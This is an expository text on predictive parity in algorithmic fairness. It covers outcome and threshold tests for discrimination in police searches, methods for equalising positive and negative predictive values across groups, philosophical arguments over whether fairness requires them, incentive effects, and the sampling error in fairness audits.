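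The problem arose with a test for discrimination by human decision-makers. The economist Gary Becker proposed judging lenders by how often their borrowers repay, as Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel recount in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016). If a lender approves minority applicants only when they are exceptionally qualified, its minority borrowers should repay more often than its white borrowers. Comparing loan approval rates can't show this discrimination, because the groups' applicants may differ in creditworthiness. Researchers later applied Becker's "outcome test" to police searches, comparing how often searches of different groups find contraband. The share of searches that find contraband, called the hit rate, is the PPV of an officer's decision to search.

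In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly indicates bias against Black drivers. According to *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017), the test can also miss bias, because two groups can have the same hit rate even though officers search one of them on less evidence.

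Adding the search rates still doesn't show which group officers treat more harshly. Simoiu and colleagues construct two hypothetical situations with identical rates. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband on 39% of those searched, and they search 64% of blue drivers and find contraband on 44%. In the first situation, the search threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so officers are harder on red drivers. In the second, the thresholds are 30% and 25%, so officers are harder on blue drivers. The rates still match because the blue drivers' risks vary more widely in one situation than in the other, which neither rate reveals.

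Their alternative, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds and the distributions of risk together. It assumes that risks follow beta distributions, which are related in a simple way across races and police departments. These assumptions let the model use differences between departments to distinguish thresholds from risks. They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

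| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates are a poor guide to the thresholds. The hit rate for Black drivers is only 3 percentage points below the rate for white drivers, but their estimated threshold is less than half as high. Asian drivers have an even lower hit rate, but their estimated threshold is close to that of white drivers. In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test disagree about the direction of bias. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which suggests bias against white drivers, but the estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6% against 9%), which suggests bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues concede that it is hard to know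 for sure which test is right about Raleigh. According to *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017), researchers have since used the threshold test on tens of millions of stops across the United States.

An auditor can look up a classifier's threshold but has to estimate the one police use. A common threshold shows equal treatment only if the scores are calibrated in each group. If the scores overstate one group's risk, the classifier flags its members at a lower actual risk than other people, even though the threshold is the same.

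### What it costs to equalise the PPVs

In the three-score example, a designer who wants PPV parity can make the rule stricter for group A or more lenient for group B. Suppose the target is B's PPV of 84%. Group A can flag all the people who score 0.9, who make up 10% of the group, and add people who score 0.6 until the average falls to 0.84. If x is the share of the whole group that it adds,

(0.09 + 0.6x) / (0.10 + x) = 0.84, so x = 0.025

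The classifier now flags only 25 of the 400 members of A who score 0.6 (6.25%), chosen at random. It still flags everyone in B with that score. The number of missed positives in A rises from 100 to 325, and A's false omission rate rises from 20% to 37%.

The other option is to lower B's PPV to 66%. This requires flagging about 196 members of B who score only 0.2, most of whom do not have the outcome.

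| | One threshold | Stricter for A | More lenient for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, A and B | 50% and 50% | 12.5% and 50% | 50% and 70% |
| PPV, A and B | 66% and 84% | 84% and 84% | 66% and 66% |
| FOR, A and B | 20% and 20% | 37% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| Correct predictions, A and B | 73% and 82% | 65.5% and 82% | 73% and 70% |

If the groups are equally large and both kinds of error are equally bad, the stricter rule for A achieves PPV parity with the smallest loss of correct predictions, but it makes the previously equal NPVs unequal. The more lenient rule for B gives full predictive parity but loses more correct predictions.

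### Separate thresholds for each group

Both of these rules use group thresholds, meaning that each group has its own cut-off, with a lottery among people who score exactly at it. Raising a group's threshold never lowers its PPV, so thresholds that give the groups equal PPVs are easy to search for. Canetti and colleagues prove that if the same scores occur in every group, group thresholds can give all groups the same PPV, at any value between the highest base rate and the highest score.

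Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) turn this into an algorithm called FairBayes-DPP in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, where "predictive parity" means PPV parity alone. The algorithm first estimates each person's probability of having the outcome. It then tries many thresholds for one group, finds the thresholds for the other groups that give the same PPV, and keeps the set with the lowest weighted error.

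Accuracy fell only slightly in their experiments. In one, a neural network predicted attributes of celebrities' faces from photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. For the label "attractive", the PPV gap fell from about 17 points to 7.5, while accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.5%. For "big lips", the gap fell from 11.5 points to 2.3 and accuracy from 71.7% to 70.6%. Matching the PPVs on one set of data doesn't make them exactly equal on another. In simulations with 5,000 test cases, an average gap of about 5 points remained even where the best classifier has no gap.

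Separate group thresholds that equalise PPV can be harsher on the group that is already worse off. If a flag in the three-score example means loan approval and the outcome is repayment, group A has fewer creditworthy members and faces the stricter threshold. Canetti and colleagues describe this as a general pattern. With a common threshold, the group with more high scores tends to have the higher PPV, so equalising the PPVs means lowering the threshold for that group or raising it for the other.

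When the flag is a penalty, the effect on the disadvantaged group can be the same. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) trained its own model to predict rearrest from ProPublica's COMPAS data and used it in a hypothetical decision about whom to detain. In one version, releasing someone who would reoffend counted as ten times worse than detaining someone who would not. The best single threshold was a predicted risk of 15%, which gave PPVs of 42% for white defendants and 50% for everyone else. Under PPV parity, the best rule detained white defendants with a risk above 27% and all other defendants with a risk above 5%, which gave both groups a PPV of 49%. This rule would detain a non-white defendant with a 10% risk but release a white defendant with a 25% risk.

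### When the best rule flags lower-scoring people first

A group threshold at least ensures that no flagged person has a lower probability of the outcome than an unflagged person in the same group, which Baumann and colleagues call within-group fairness. They found that the most profitable rule under PPV parity sometimes violates this completely, flagging the people with the lowest scores and leaving out those with the highest.

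A threshold rule can't give a group a PPV below its base rate. Lowering the threshold flags more people and reduces the PPV, but once everyone is flagged, the PPV equals the base rate. If the PPV shared across groups has to be lower than one group's base rate, the classifier must leave out some of that group's highest scorers. If flags at this PPV are worth having on average, the decision-maker wants as many as possible, and gets them by flagging people from the lowest score upwards until the average score of those flagged reaches the target PPV.

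One of their simulated populations illustrates the case. A bank gains 7 from a loan that is repaid and loses 3 from a default, so without a fairness constraint it lends to anyone whose probability of repaying is above 30%. The base rate of repayment is about 40% in the first group and 60% in the second, and this rule gives PPVs of 51% and 63%. If the groups are equally large, the best rule under PPV parity lends to people above a threshold of 44% in the first group and 8% in the second, and both groups have a PPV of 60%. If the second group is a tenth the size of the first, the best common PPV is 56%. The threshold for the first group is then 37%, but the second group's PPV would be 60% even if the bank lent to everyone in it. To lower it to 56%, the bank refuses the members of the second group who are most likely to repay, the roughly 12% whose probability is above 84%.

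Group size matters because the bank has to give up profit in one group or the other. To keep the common PPV at 60%, it would have to turn away everyone in the large group with a repayment probability between 37% and 44%, all of whom are profitable. Refusing the best customers in the small group costs it less. PPV parity doesn't force the bank to refuse them, because the ordinary thresholds from the case of equal groups would still give equal PPVs, at a lower profit. A regulator could therefore demand PPV parity and also forbid lenders to pass over higher-scoring applicants.

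Zeng and colleagues give a condition that rules the problem out. If the lowest group PPV under the best single threshold is at least as high as the highest group base rate, every optimal rule under PPV parity uses ordinary group thresholds. The three-score example meets this condition, since its lowest PPV is 66% and its highest base rate is 52%. The bank example doesn't, since its lowest PPV is 51% and its highest base rate is 60%. Failing the condition doesn't always lead to a reversal, as the case of equally large groups shows. But when it fails with two groups, Zeng and colleagues prove, under a mild technical assumption, that no threshold rule is optimal once the group with the high base rate is a small enough share of the population. FairBayes-DPP checks the condition before it sets any thresholds and recommends a different fairness measure if the data fail. The condition always holds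 when every base rate is below the single threshold, so it is most likely to hold where few people can be flagged or false positives are serious errors, as in admissions to a selective school.

### Equalising both predictive values by abstaining

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise the PPVs or the NPVs, but generally not both, because moving a group's threshold changes both values at once. Canetti and colleagues add a second threshold per group. The classifier flags people above the upper threshold, clears people below the lower one, and makes no prediction about those in between, who go to another decision-maker, such as a parole board. The upper threshold then controls the PPV and the lower one controls the NPV.

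In the three-score example, the classifier could flag 125 members of A, clear the 500 who score 0.2 and abstain on the remaining 375. It would still flag 500 members of B and clear 500. Both groups would have a PPV of 84% and an NPV of 80%, but the classifier would abstain only on members of A. On the COMPAS data, the two-threshold method approximately equalised both predictive values while abstaining on fewer than 20% of defendants, but it was much stricter on Black defendants than on white defendants.

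Abstaining more widely can equalise the error rates too, if the remaining members of each group have the same distribution of scores. In the example, the classifier would abstain on 300 members of A who score 0.6 and 300 members of B who score 0.9. Each group then has 500 people left at 0.2, 100 at 0.6 and 100 at 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, both groups have a PPV of 75%, an NPV of 80%, a false positive rate of 11% and a false negative rate of 40%. The impossibility results don't apply here because the remaining members of both groups have the same base rate, 36%.

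This method leaves many decisions open. On the COMPAS data, it abstained on about a quarter of each group. When it abstained only on white defendants, it also left about a quarter of all decisions open, and when it abstained only on Black defendants, it left 36% open. It can also abstain on people whose cases are not uncertain. In the example, it abstains on three quarters of the members of B with the highest score. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that equality among the decided cases guarantees nothing about the process as a whole, which still can't have both equal predictive values and equal error rates. If the parole board is less accurate for one group, the inequality returns at that stage.

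### The exact solution without abstaining

Benger and Ligett show how to find the best classifier with full predictive parity when the classifier must make a prediction about everyone. They start with a single group and ask which pairs of positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR) are attainable. At a fixed flag rate, the group's base rate π is a fixed weighted average of the PPV and the FOR, so when one is plotted against the other, all attainable pairs lie on a straight line through (π, π), the point that random flagging gives. The best point on the line comes from flagging people from the highest score down until the flag rate is reached. A classifier can reach any point between these two by mixing this rule with random flagging.

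Repeating this for every flag rate from 0 to 1 fills in a region, and threshold rules produce its outer edge. Each group has its own region, and a classifier can have predictive parity only at a pair that lies in both. The best such pair is on the edge of the overlap, whether "best" means the smallest loss from errors or the smallest departure from equal error rates. The algorithm follows this edge in pieces and solves a quadratic equation on each piece.

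A point on the edge of the overlap is usually on the edge of only one group's region. That group can reach the point with a threshold. The other group's predictions could be better, but they have to be made worse to match, and no threshold will do that.

In the three-score example, suppose the common PPV is to be 84%, so that A has an FOR of 37%. Group B could have an FOR of 20% at that PPV, but the classifier has to raise it to 37% to match A. By the flag-rate formula, it may then flag only 317 members of B instead of 500. If it chose the 317 with the highest scores, the PPV would be 90%, which is too high. It could instead draw lots among all 500 people who score 0.6 or 0.9. About 146 people with a score of 0.9 would then go unflagged, while 63 people with a score of 0.6 would be flagged. Any other rule with the same PPV and FOR would also pass over some people in favour of others with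 lower scores.

Baumann and colleagues prove that, where predictive parity is possible, the optimal rule causes this kind of within-group unfairness in every group except one. Their proof assumes that scores vary continuously. With only a few distinct scores there can be exceptions, and the more lenient rule for B in the earlier table is one. It flags people at random from among those who score 0.2, so nobody loses out to someone with a lower score. With finely graded scores, the classifier would flag the riskiest of these people first, B's FOR would fall below A's, and the exception would disappear.

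Benger and Ligett report modest losses of accuracy on real data:

- **Credit scores.** The outcome was repayment, and the groups were white and Black borrowers. The unconstrained classifier had PPVs of 91% and 79% and FORs of 20% and 13%. The best classifier with predictive parity had a PPV of 91% and an FOR of 23% in both groups, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%.
- **COMPAS.** The best rule flagged every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more. No threshold could produce the matching rule for white defendants, and the closest one was a score of 6 or more.
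- **Income in California.** The groups were men and women, and the model had to estimate calibrated scores from data. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%, and the average gaps on new data were about half a point in PPV and 0.4 points in FOR.

The credit result again disadvantages the group with the lower PPV. Among Black applicants predicted to default, the share who would repay rises from 13% to 23%. The COMPAS result is less certain than the other two, because Benger and Ligett had no official calibrated scores and assumed that each score meant the same for both races.

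Exact predictive parity becomes harder to achieve with more groups. The common PPV must be above the highest base rate and the common FOR below the lowest, and the pair must lie in every group's region. Each additional group can shrink the overlap between these regions. If the overlap is empty, no classifier that both flags and clears people in every group has predictive parity. Benger and Ligett suggest that designers with many groups instead aim for the smallest differences in PPV and FOR.

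## Whether fairness requires equal predictive values

Northpointe's case for predictive values began from the fact that a judge has only the score to go on. Spelled out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A decision-maker sees the prediction and not the outcome.
2. Fairness therefore requires that the same prediction carry the same evidential weight for everyone, whichever group they belong to.
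3. A prediction carries the same evidential weight in two groups only if its predictive value is the same in both.
4. So a fair classifier has equal PPVs and equal NPVs across groups.

Critics have attacked each of the three premises.

### What the decision-maker knows

No judge at a bail hearing knows who will reoffend, so premise 1 is true. But the PPV is the right degree of belief for someone who knows only that a person was flagged, and a judge usually knows more. A judge who has read the case files may reasonably assign different probabilities to two people with the same flag, even when the PPVs are equal. The argument fits best where the flag alone triggers the decision.

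It is also unclear why the decision-maker's point of view should determine what is fair. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. PPV parity fits this description, since the share of borrowers who repay is what a lender wants to know. Kasy would rather study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare. A defender of PPV parity can reply that people can only follow rules that use information they have. That is true of the rule a judge applies, but an auditor who learns the outcomes later can calculate error rates as easily as predictive values. So premise 1 explains why predictive values are useful to decision-makers, but only weakly supports premise 2.

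### What "the same evidential weight" means

Statisticians often measure the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds. In the first worked example, a flag multiplied the odds by eight in both groups, but the PPVs differed by 30 percentage points. If "evidential weight" means the likelihood ratio, premise 3 is false, and premise 2 fits equal error rates better than equal predictive values.

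The argument needs another meaning, which Hedden (2021) makes explicit for scores in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. The probability we assign to a person having the outcome, given their score, should not depend on their group. This requirement concerns the decision-maker's resulting belief, not how much the prediction changed it.

The best reason to care whether predictive values are equal across groups is that unequal values may lead decision-makers to treat people with the same score differently. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, imagines a score for college applicants on which men with a 7 have a 70% chance of graduating and women with a 7 have a 60% chance. An admissions committee would then have a reason to prefer men to women with the same score, which it would not have if the predictive values were equal.

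But they remove it only for the groups that someone has checked. Hu (2024) points out in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that everyone belongs to many groups at once. A hypothetical set of 200 flagged people shows how much this matters.

| Flagged people | Number | Have the outcome | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Older women | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Younger men | 50 | 20 | 40% |
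| Older men | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The PPV is 60% for women, men, younger people and older people, so an auditor who compared the sexes and then the age groups would find PPV parity both times. Yet a flag on a younger woman is right twice as often as a flag on a younger man. Philosophers call this the reference class problem: a person belongs to many classes, the probability differs from class to class, and nothing in the statistics identifies the right class. Checking combinations of age and sex would solve this case but not the general problem. Hu notes that for any imperfect predictor, one can define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. Hu argues that the problem also affects other statistical criteria that compare groups.

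A defender can answer by narrowing premise 2 to protected groups, so that fairness forbids only differences in evidential weight that follow race, sex and the like. This version survives Hu's objection, but it no longer guarantees each individual that a flag means the same for them as for others. Defenders also need a moral argument for which groups to include. Even with the right groups, auditors can be misled when they cross those categories with others. Fleisher describes a case from the philosopher Benjamin Eva in which an insurer's score is miscalibrated across four groups of drivers, defined by age and credit rating, but still seems fair to young and old drivers.

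Others doubt that people accept premise 2 outside computing. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that algorithms should not face a stricter standard. Hellman (2020) gives a similar example in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, in which a professor sets an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. Suppose the errors are good grades for badly prepared men. Anyone who reads the grades without knowing the students' sex will then trust every good grade less, so well-prepared students of both sexes can no longer stand out. Hellman concludes that well-prepared students may have a complaint about a poor exam, but men have no complaint of unfair treatment relative to women.

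This conclusion depends on whoever reads the grades not knowing who is a man. An employer who knows can discount men's grades but not women's, and then the exam's errors harm only well-prepared men. Judges and employers generally know which group a person belongs to, so equal predictive values matter more in practice than the example suggests.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden's main argument is a thought experiment meant to show that a perfectly fair predictor can have unequal predictive values. Each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then enters room A or room B at random. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and flags anyone with a score above 0.5 as a "heads person". It does not use the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

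In Hedden's example, room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, heads | 9 | 6 |
| Flagged, tails | 3 | 4 |
| Not flagged, heads | 1 | 4 |
| Not flagged, tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
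| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| NPV | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Hedden examines eleven statistical criteria, and this predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. The violations result from infra-marginality, since room A contains clear cases and room B contains close ones. If the predictor is fair, then neither PPV parity nor NPV parity is necessary for fairness.

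One objection is that nothing is at stake in the rooms, so nothing there could be unfair. Hedden replies that the predictions could carry prizes and still not treat anyone unfairly because of their room. Another objection is that rooms are nothing like races, which have a history of oppression and influence how people live. Hedden grants this but answers that a single fair case with unequal predictive values is enough to show that fairness does not require equal ones.

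The logic of that answer is sound, but a lasting gap between races needs further explanation, unlike the gap between rooms. In the example, chance alone decided who went into which room. Race isn't assigned by chance, so a lasting gap between races has another cause, which may be an injustice or a fault in the classifier. Hedden accepts that unequal predictive values can be prima facie evidence of unfairness, meaning evidence that counts unless something outweighs it.

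The example also raises a problem for calibration. Suppose people see only the predictor's flags and not the labels. The flags are then a score with two values, and a flag means a 75% chance of heads in room A but a 60% chance in room B. Anyone who thinks every score must have the same evidential value in each group should call this unfair, although the predictions haven't changed. Hedden could reply that the standard applies to the most detailed score available. An agency that gives judges calibrated scores would then meet the standard, but it might not if it gave them only flags.

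### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's argument for coins but deny that it covers most machine learning. They distinguish predictions that use data about one person from predictions that use data about similar people. Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary of the paper that one can toss a single coin a thousand times and learn its bias, but can almost never observe one person often enough to do the same. A lender, for example, judges an applicant by how other borrowers behaved. Viganò and colleagues consider this difference morally important, so a criterion that predictions about coins can violate without being unfair might still be necessary for fair predictions about people.

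Hertweck also considers the view that judging people by others' behaviour is always wrong, which would make the choice of criterion pointless. Hertweck replies that the duty to treat people as individuals can give way to other duties, such as preventing a greater harm, and that the predictions still have to be fair when it does.

Fleisher answers Viganò and colleagues by changing the example. In the new version, a factory makes coins in batches, and all the coins in a batch have the same bias. The labels come from past tosses of other coins in the batch, so the predictor infers one coin's behaviour from that of others. The predictions decide who receives a scarce good that society has chosen to distribute by lottery. The predictive values can still be just as unequal, and the procedure seems just as fair.

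This shows that using data about others is not enough to make PPV parity or NPV parity necessary. But Fleisher stipulates that the coins come from uniform batches, while a lender has to decide which past borrowers count as similar to an applicant. This is Hu's reference class problem, and a poor choice of comparison can be unfair to a group. Viganò and colleagues therefore identify a way unfairness can enter, but they have not shown that unequal predictive values are always unfair when it does.

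### Base rate tracking

Eva has proposed a different criterion, which Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, restates and defends. Base rate tracking requires that

difference in average score between groups = difference in base rate between groups

This criterion lets a predictor treat groups differently only in proportion to a relevant difference between them. Hedden's predictor meets it, since the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room. Any score calibrated within groups also meets it, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate.

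The criterion adds a requirement when scores meet only a weaker form of calibration, in which each score corresponds to the same risk in every group but need not equal that risk. Suppose a tool gives scores of 0.2 and 0.9, which correspond to true risks of 0.4 and 0.6 in both groups. In one group 80% of people get the high score, and in the other 20% do. The base rates are 0.56 and 0.44, a gap of 0.12, but the average scores are 0.76 and 0.34, a gap of 0.42. The tool meets the weaker form of calibration but greatly exaggerates the difference in risk between the groups.

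Eva writes about scores but notes that most of the discussion carries over to yes-or-no predictions. The natural version for flags requires the gap in flag rates to equal the gap in base rates. Full predictive parity always makes the gap in flag rates larger than that unless prediction is perfect. Equal error rates err in the other direction, because they multiply the gap in base rates by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For the COMPAS defendants, whose base rates differ by 12 points, the gaps in flag rates would be:

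| Classifier | Gap in flag rates |
|---|---|
| Predictive parity, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FOR of 0.3 | 40 points |
| Actual COMPAS flags | 24 points |
| Base rate tracking | 12 points |
| White defendants' error rates for both groups | 3.5 points |

Someone who finds Eva's principle convincing for flags therefore has a reason to reject predictive parity whenever base rates differ.

Base rate tracking has counterexamples of its own. Fleisher imagines a city that must decide which houses need treatment for lead paint. Black homeowners' houses are more likely to have it, treatment is cheap, and a missed house could poison a child. The city's system gives every house the maximum score, so every house gets treatment. This violates base rate tracking, because the groups have the same average score despite their different base rates. It also violates calibration and PPV parity, since a recommendation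 to treat is right more often for Black homeowners. But nobody has a reasonable complaint. Fleisher concludes that meeting or violating any of these criteria is only evidence about fairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the task and on what else people know about it.

The lead-paint case works because the city can treat every house. If it could afford to treat only half of them, giving everyone the maximum score would be useless, because the city would still have to choose whose houses to treat.

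### Belief and action

Hellman rejects the step from evidence to fairness altogether. Predictive values bear on what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how we treat people. Two examples separate belief from action:

- **The bat.** Hellman describes a mother who finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal.
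- **The juror.** A juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. That is too little to convict John of a crime but enough to hold him liable in a civil suit, because a wrongful conviction is a worse mistake than a wrongful finding of civil liability.

A confident belief is sometimes unnecessary for deciding what to do, and sometimes not enough. It also matters how harmful each possible error would be, which is why Hellman gives more weight to error rates. Suppose a medical test is used on two groups, the Greens and the Blues. Its PPV is 75% for Greens and 76% for Blues, and its NPV is 70% for Greens and 72% for Blues. It wrongly flags 59% of healthy Greens but only 8% of healthy Blues, and it misses 9% of sick Greens but 58% of sick Blues. A doctor can trust the results about equally in both groups, but most of the errors are false positives among Greens and false negatives among Blues.

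Hellman's distinction is useful, but predictive values are still relevant to fair treatment. By Hellman's account, what we do depends on what we believe as well as on the stakes. If a court convicted members of one group on 75% confidence and everyone else on 95%, this difference in the strength of the evidence would plainly be unfair. A judge who treats all flags alike does something similar when PPVs differ between groups. Hu quotes the philosopher Robert Long, who makes this point about miscalibrated scores, arguing that using them is "equivalent to implementing inappropriate decision thresholds".

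Some philosophers also hold that a belief can wrong someone by itself. Hedden cites the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman mistook him for staff and asked him to fetch her coat. The woman acted on her belief, so the case is not a clean test, but it suggests that the line between belief and treatment is less sharp than Hellman's argument requires.

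Hellman proposes a difference between groups in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as a warning sign, and does not require equal error rates either. This ratio is about 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues. In Hedden's example it is 3 for one room and 1 for the other, although the predictor is fair, so equal ratios cannot be a strict requirement. Hellman treats a difference as a reason to suspect biased data or the compounding of an earlier injustice, which is close to Fleisher's view of all such criteria.

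### Who bears which harm

If the consequences of errors matter, the right criterion may depend on how a flag affects people. On this view, an auditor should compare PPVs across groups when a flag brings a penalty or a scarce benefit, and NPVs when an unflagged person may go without help.

Fleisher reports a case from the philosopher Clinton Castro that shows why it matters how a classifier's predictions are used. A court offers free anger-management counselling to defendants whom an accurate, calibrated tool rates as likely to become violent. Men have a much higher base rate of violence and a higher false positive rate. Few people would object, since an unnecessary offer of counselling does little harm. If the same ratings led to detention, the same false positive rates would be grounds for serious complaint.

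A Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud is an example of a punitive use. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports that the system disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities, and led to wrongful accusations and financial ruin. One minus the PPV is the share of accusations that are false. If that share is higher for one group, investigators who treat all flags alike are accusing its members on weaker evidence.

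Yet PPV parity can miss the worst harm in such a system. Take two invented groups of 1,000 families:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Families committing fraud | 20 | 120 |
| Flagged, committing fraud | 10 | 100 |
| Flagged, innocent | 10 | 100 |
| PPV | 50% | 50% |
| Innocent families flagged | 10/980 = 1% | 100/880 = 11% |

The PPVs are equal, but an innocent family in the second group is 11 times as likely to face an accusation. The harm-based view is right that false positives are the errors to count in a punitive use, but it doesn't settle whether to divide them by the number of flags or by the number of innocent people. A punitive system needs both the PPV, which shows how far investigators should trust a flag, and the false positive rate, which shows how often innocent families are accused.

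Which group has grounds to complain about unequal PPVs depends on whether a positive prediction brings a penalty or a scarce benefit. Under a penalty, it is the group with the lower PPV. With a scarce benefit, it is the group with the higher PPV, because, as in Becker's outcome test, the higher PPV suggests that the decision-maker demands stronger evidence from that group's members. Infra-marginality can produce the same gap, since groups with different risk distributions can have different PPVs even when the decision-maker applies the same threshold to both.

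*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes an assistive algorithm in the United States that selects patients for extra care and covers roughly 200 million people a year. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it selected, and correcting its bias would have raised the figure to 46.5%. Selecting a patient unnecessarily does that patient little harm, but a sick patient who is not selected misses out on care. The false omission rate is the share of unselected patients who needed the help. Comparing this rate between Black and white patients addresses the main harm, provided that the auditor uses illness as the outcome rather than medical spending, which the algorithm predicted.

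False negatives can also be divided by either of two totals. The false negative rate divides them by all sick patients, which gives a sick patient's chance of missing out on care. The false omission rate divides them by all patients the hospital has passed over. It is more useful when the hospital is deciding whether to re-examine those patients, since it gives the share of checks that would find someone in need.

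### How the criteria change incentives

Everything so far has taken people's behaviour as given, but people sometimes choose the outcome that a classifier predicts. They may decide whether to commit a crime or learn a skill, and the decision can depend on how the classifier will treat them. Suppose a flag brings a penalty L and committing an offence brings a gain G. Offending raises a person's chance of a flag from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so someone who cares only about these costs and gains will refrain if

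G < (true positive rate − false positive rate) × L

Equal error rates therefore give members of every group the same incentive not to offend, but predictive parity does not. Groups X and Z in the first invented set had full predictive parity, yet offending raises the chance of a flag by 53 percentage points in X (from 4% to 57%) and by 67 in Z (from 22% to 89%). The penalty deters members of Z more, but both innocent and guilty members of Z are more likely to face it than their counterparts in X.

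Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, turn this observation into two standards. An algorithm is "envy free" if nobody wishes, before classification, to belong to another group, and "prejudice free" if nobody wishes this afterwards. They show that envy freeness requires equal error rates for yes-or-no predictions, assuming that people's preferences do not depend on their group. Predictive parity guarantees prejudice freeness, because once a person's flag is known, an observer learns nothing more about their behaviour from their group. Groups X and Z fail the first standard and meet the second. The two criteria conflict when base rates differ, so a designer has to choose whether to protect people before or after the decision.

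Patty and Penn describe a model by Jung and colleagues (2020) in which the designer wants only to minimise crime, and the best algorithm typically has equal error rates. When people are selected for a job or a school place, what happens afterwards may matter more, because employers and colleagues continue to judge them by the fact that they were selected.

These results apply only where people choose the outcome and have some idea of the error rates they face. A classifier for an inherited disease, for example, cannot change who has it. The results also assume that the designer can commit to a rule in advance. In Patty and Penn's related model of hiring, the employer cannot commit and picks whoever looks best at the time, and its decisions satisfy a version of calibration. Fleisher also notes that ordinary machine learning often produces calibrated scores without any fairness constraint.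 A requirement close to what decision-makers would do anyway constrains them little, which gives some support to Kasy's suspicion about whose interests it serves.

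## Sampling error when two groups are compared

PPV parity and NPV parity are claims about the whole population that a classifier sorts. An auditor sees only an audit sample, the people whose predictions and outcomes are both on record. Another sample from the same population would, by chance, give somewhat different predictive values. An auditor will almost always find some gap between groups, whether or not a true gap exists, and so has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

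### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. If an auditor estimates a proportion p from n randomly chosen people, then

standard error = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

The auditor doesn't know p, so they use the estimate instead. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

When samples are large, estimates from repeated samples follow an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true value, a result known as the central limit theorem (CLT). About 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so auditors commonly report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. The 95% is the share of such intervals that should contain the true value over many repeated samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer,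 Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people often misread it as the probability that the true value lies in the one interval they have calculated.

When the two groups consist of different people, their errors are independent, and the standard error of the gap is

√[ (standard error in first group)² + (standard error in second group)² ]

If one group's standard error is much larger than the other's, it accounts for nearly all of the total.

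### How few people a predictive value comes from

In the formula, n is the number of flagged people in the group for a PPV and the number of unflagged people for an NPV, not the group's total size.

We can apply the classifier from the first worked example to two groups that both have a base rate of 10%. Its true PPV and true FOR are then the same in both groups, so it has full predictive parity. The audit sample contains 5,000 people from one group and 300 from the other.

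| Measure | True value | Expected n, large group | Standard error, large group | Expected n, small group | Standard error, small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 17% | 5,000 | 0.5 points | 300 | 2.2 points |
| PPV | 47% | 850 | 1.7 points | 51 | 7.0 points |
| FOR (or NPV) | 2.4% | 4,150 | 0.2 points | 249 | 1.0 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4,500 | 0.4 points | 270 | 1.8 points |
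| False negative rate | 20% | 500 | 1.8 points | 30 | 7.3 points |

The small group's PPV is based on about 51 people, a sixth of its members. Comparing error rates instead would not avoid the problem of small samples, since the false negative rate is based on only 30 people.

The number of flagged people is also random. In 95% of samples of 300, it falls between 38 and 64, and over that range the standard error of the PPV falls from 8.1 points to 6.2. Once the auditor has the sample, n should be the actual number of flags. In large samples this extra randomness hardly matters. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves a central limit theorem for any smooth function of the cell frequencies in a confusion matrix. For a PPV, the theorem gives the formula above, with the expected number of flags as n.

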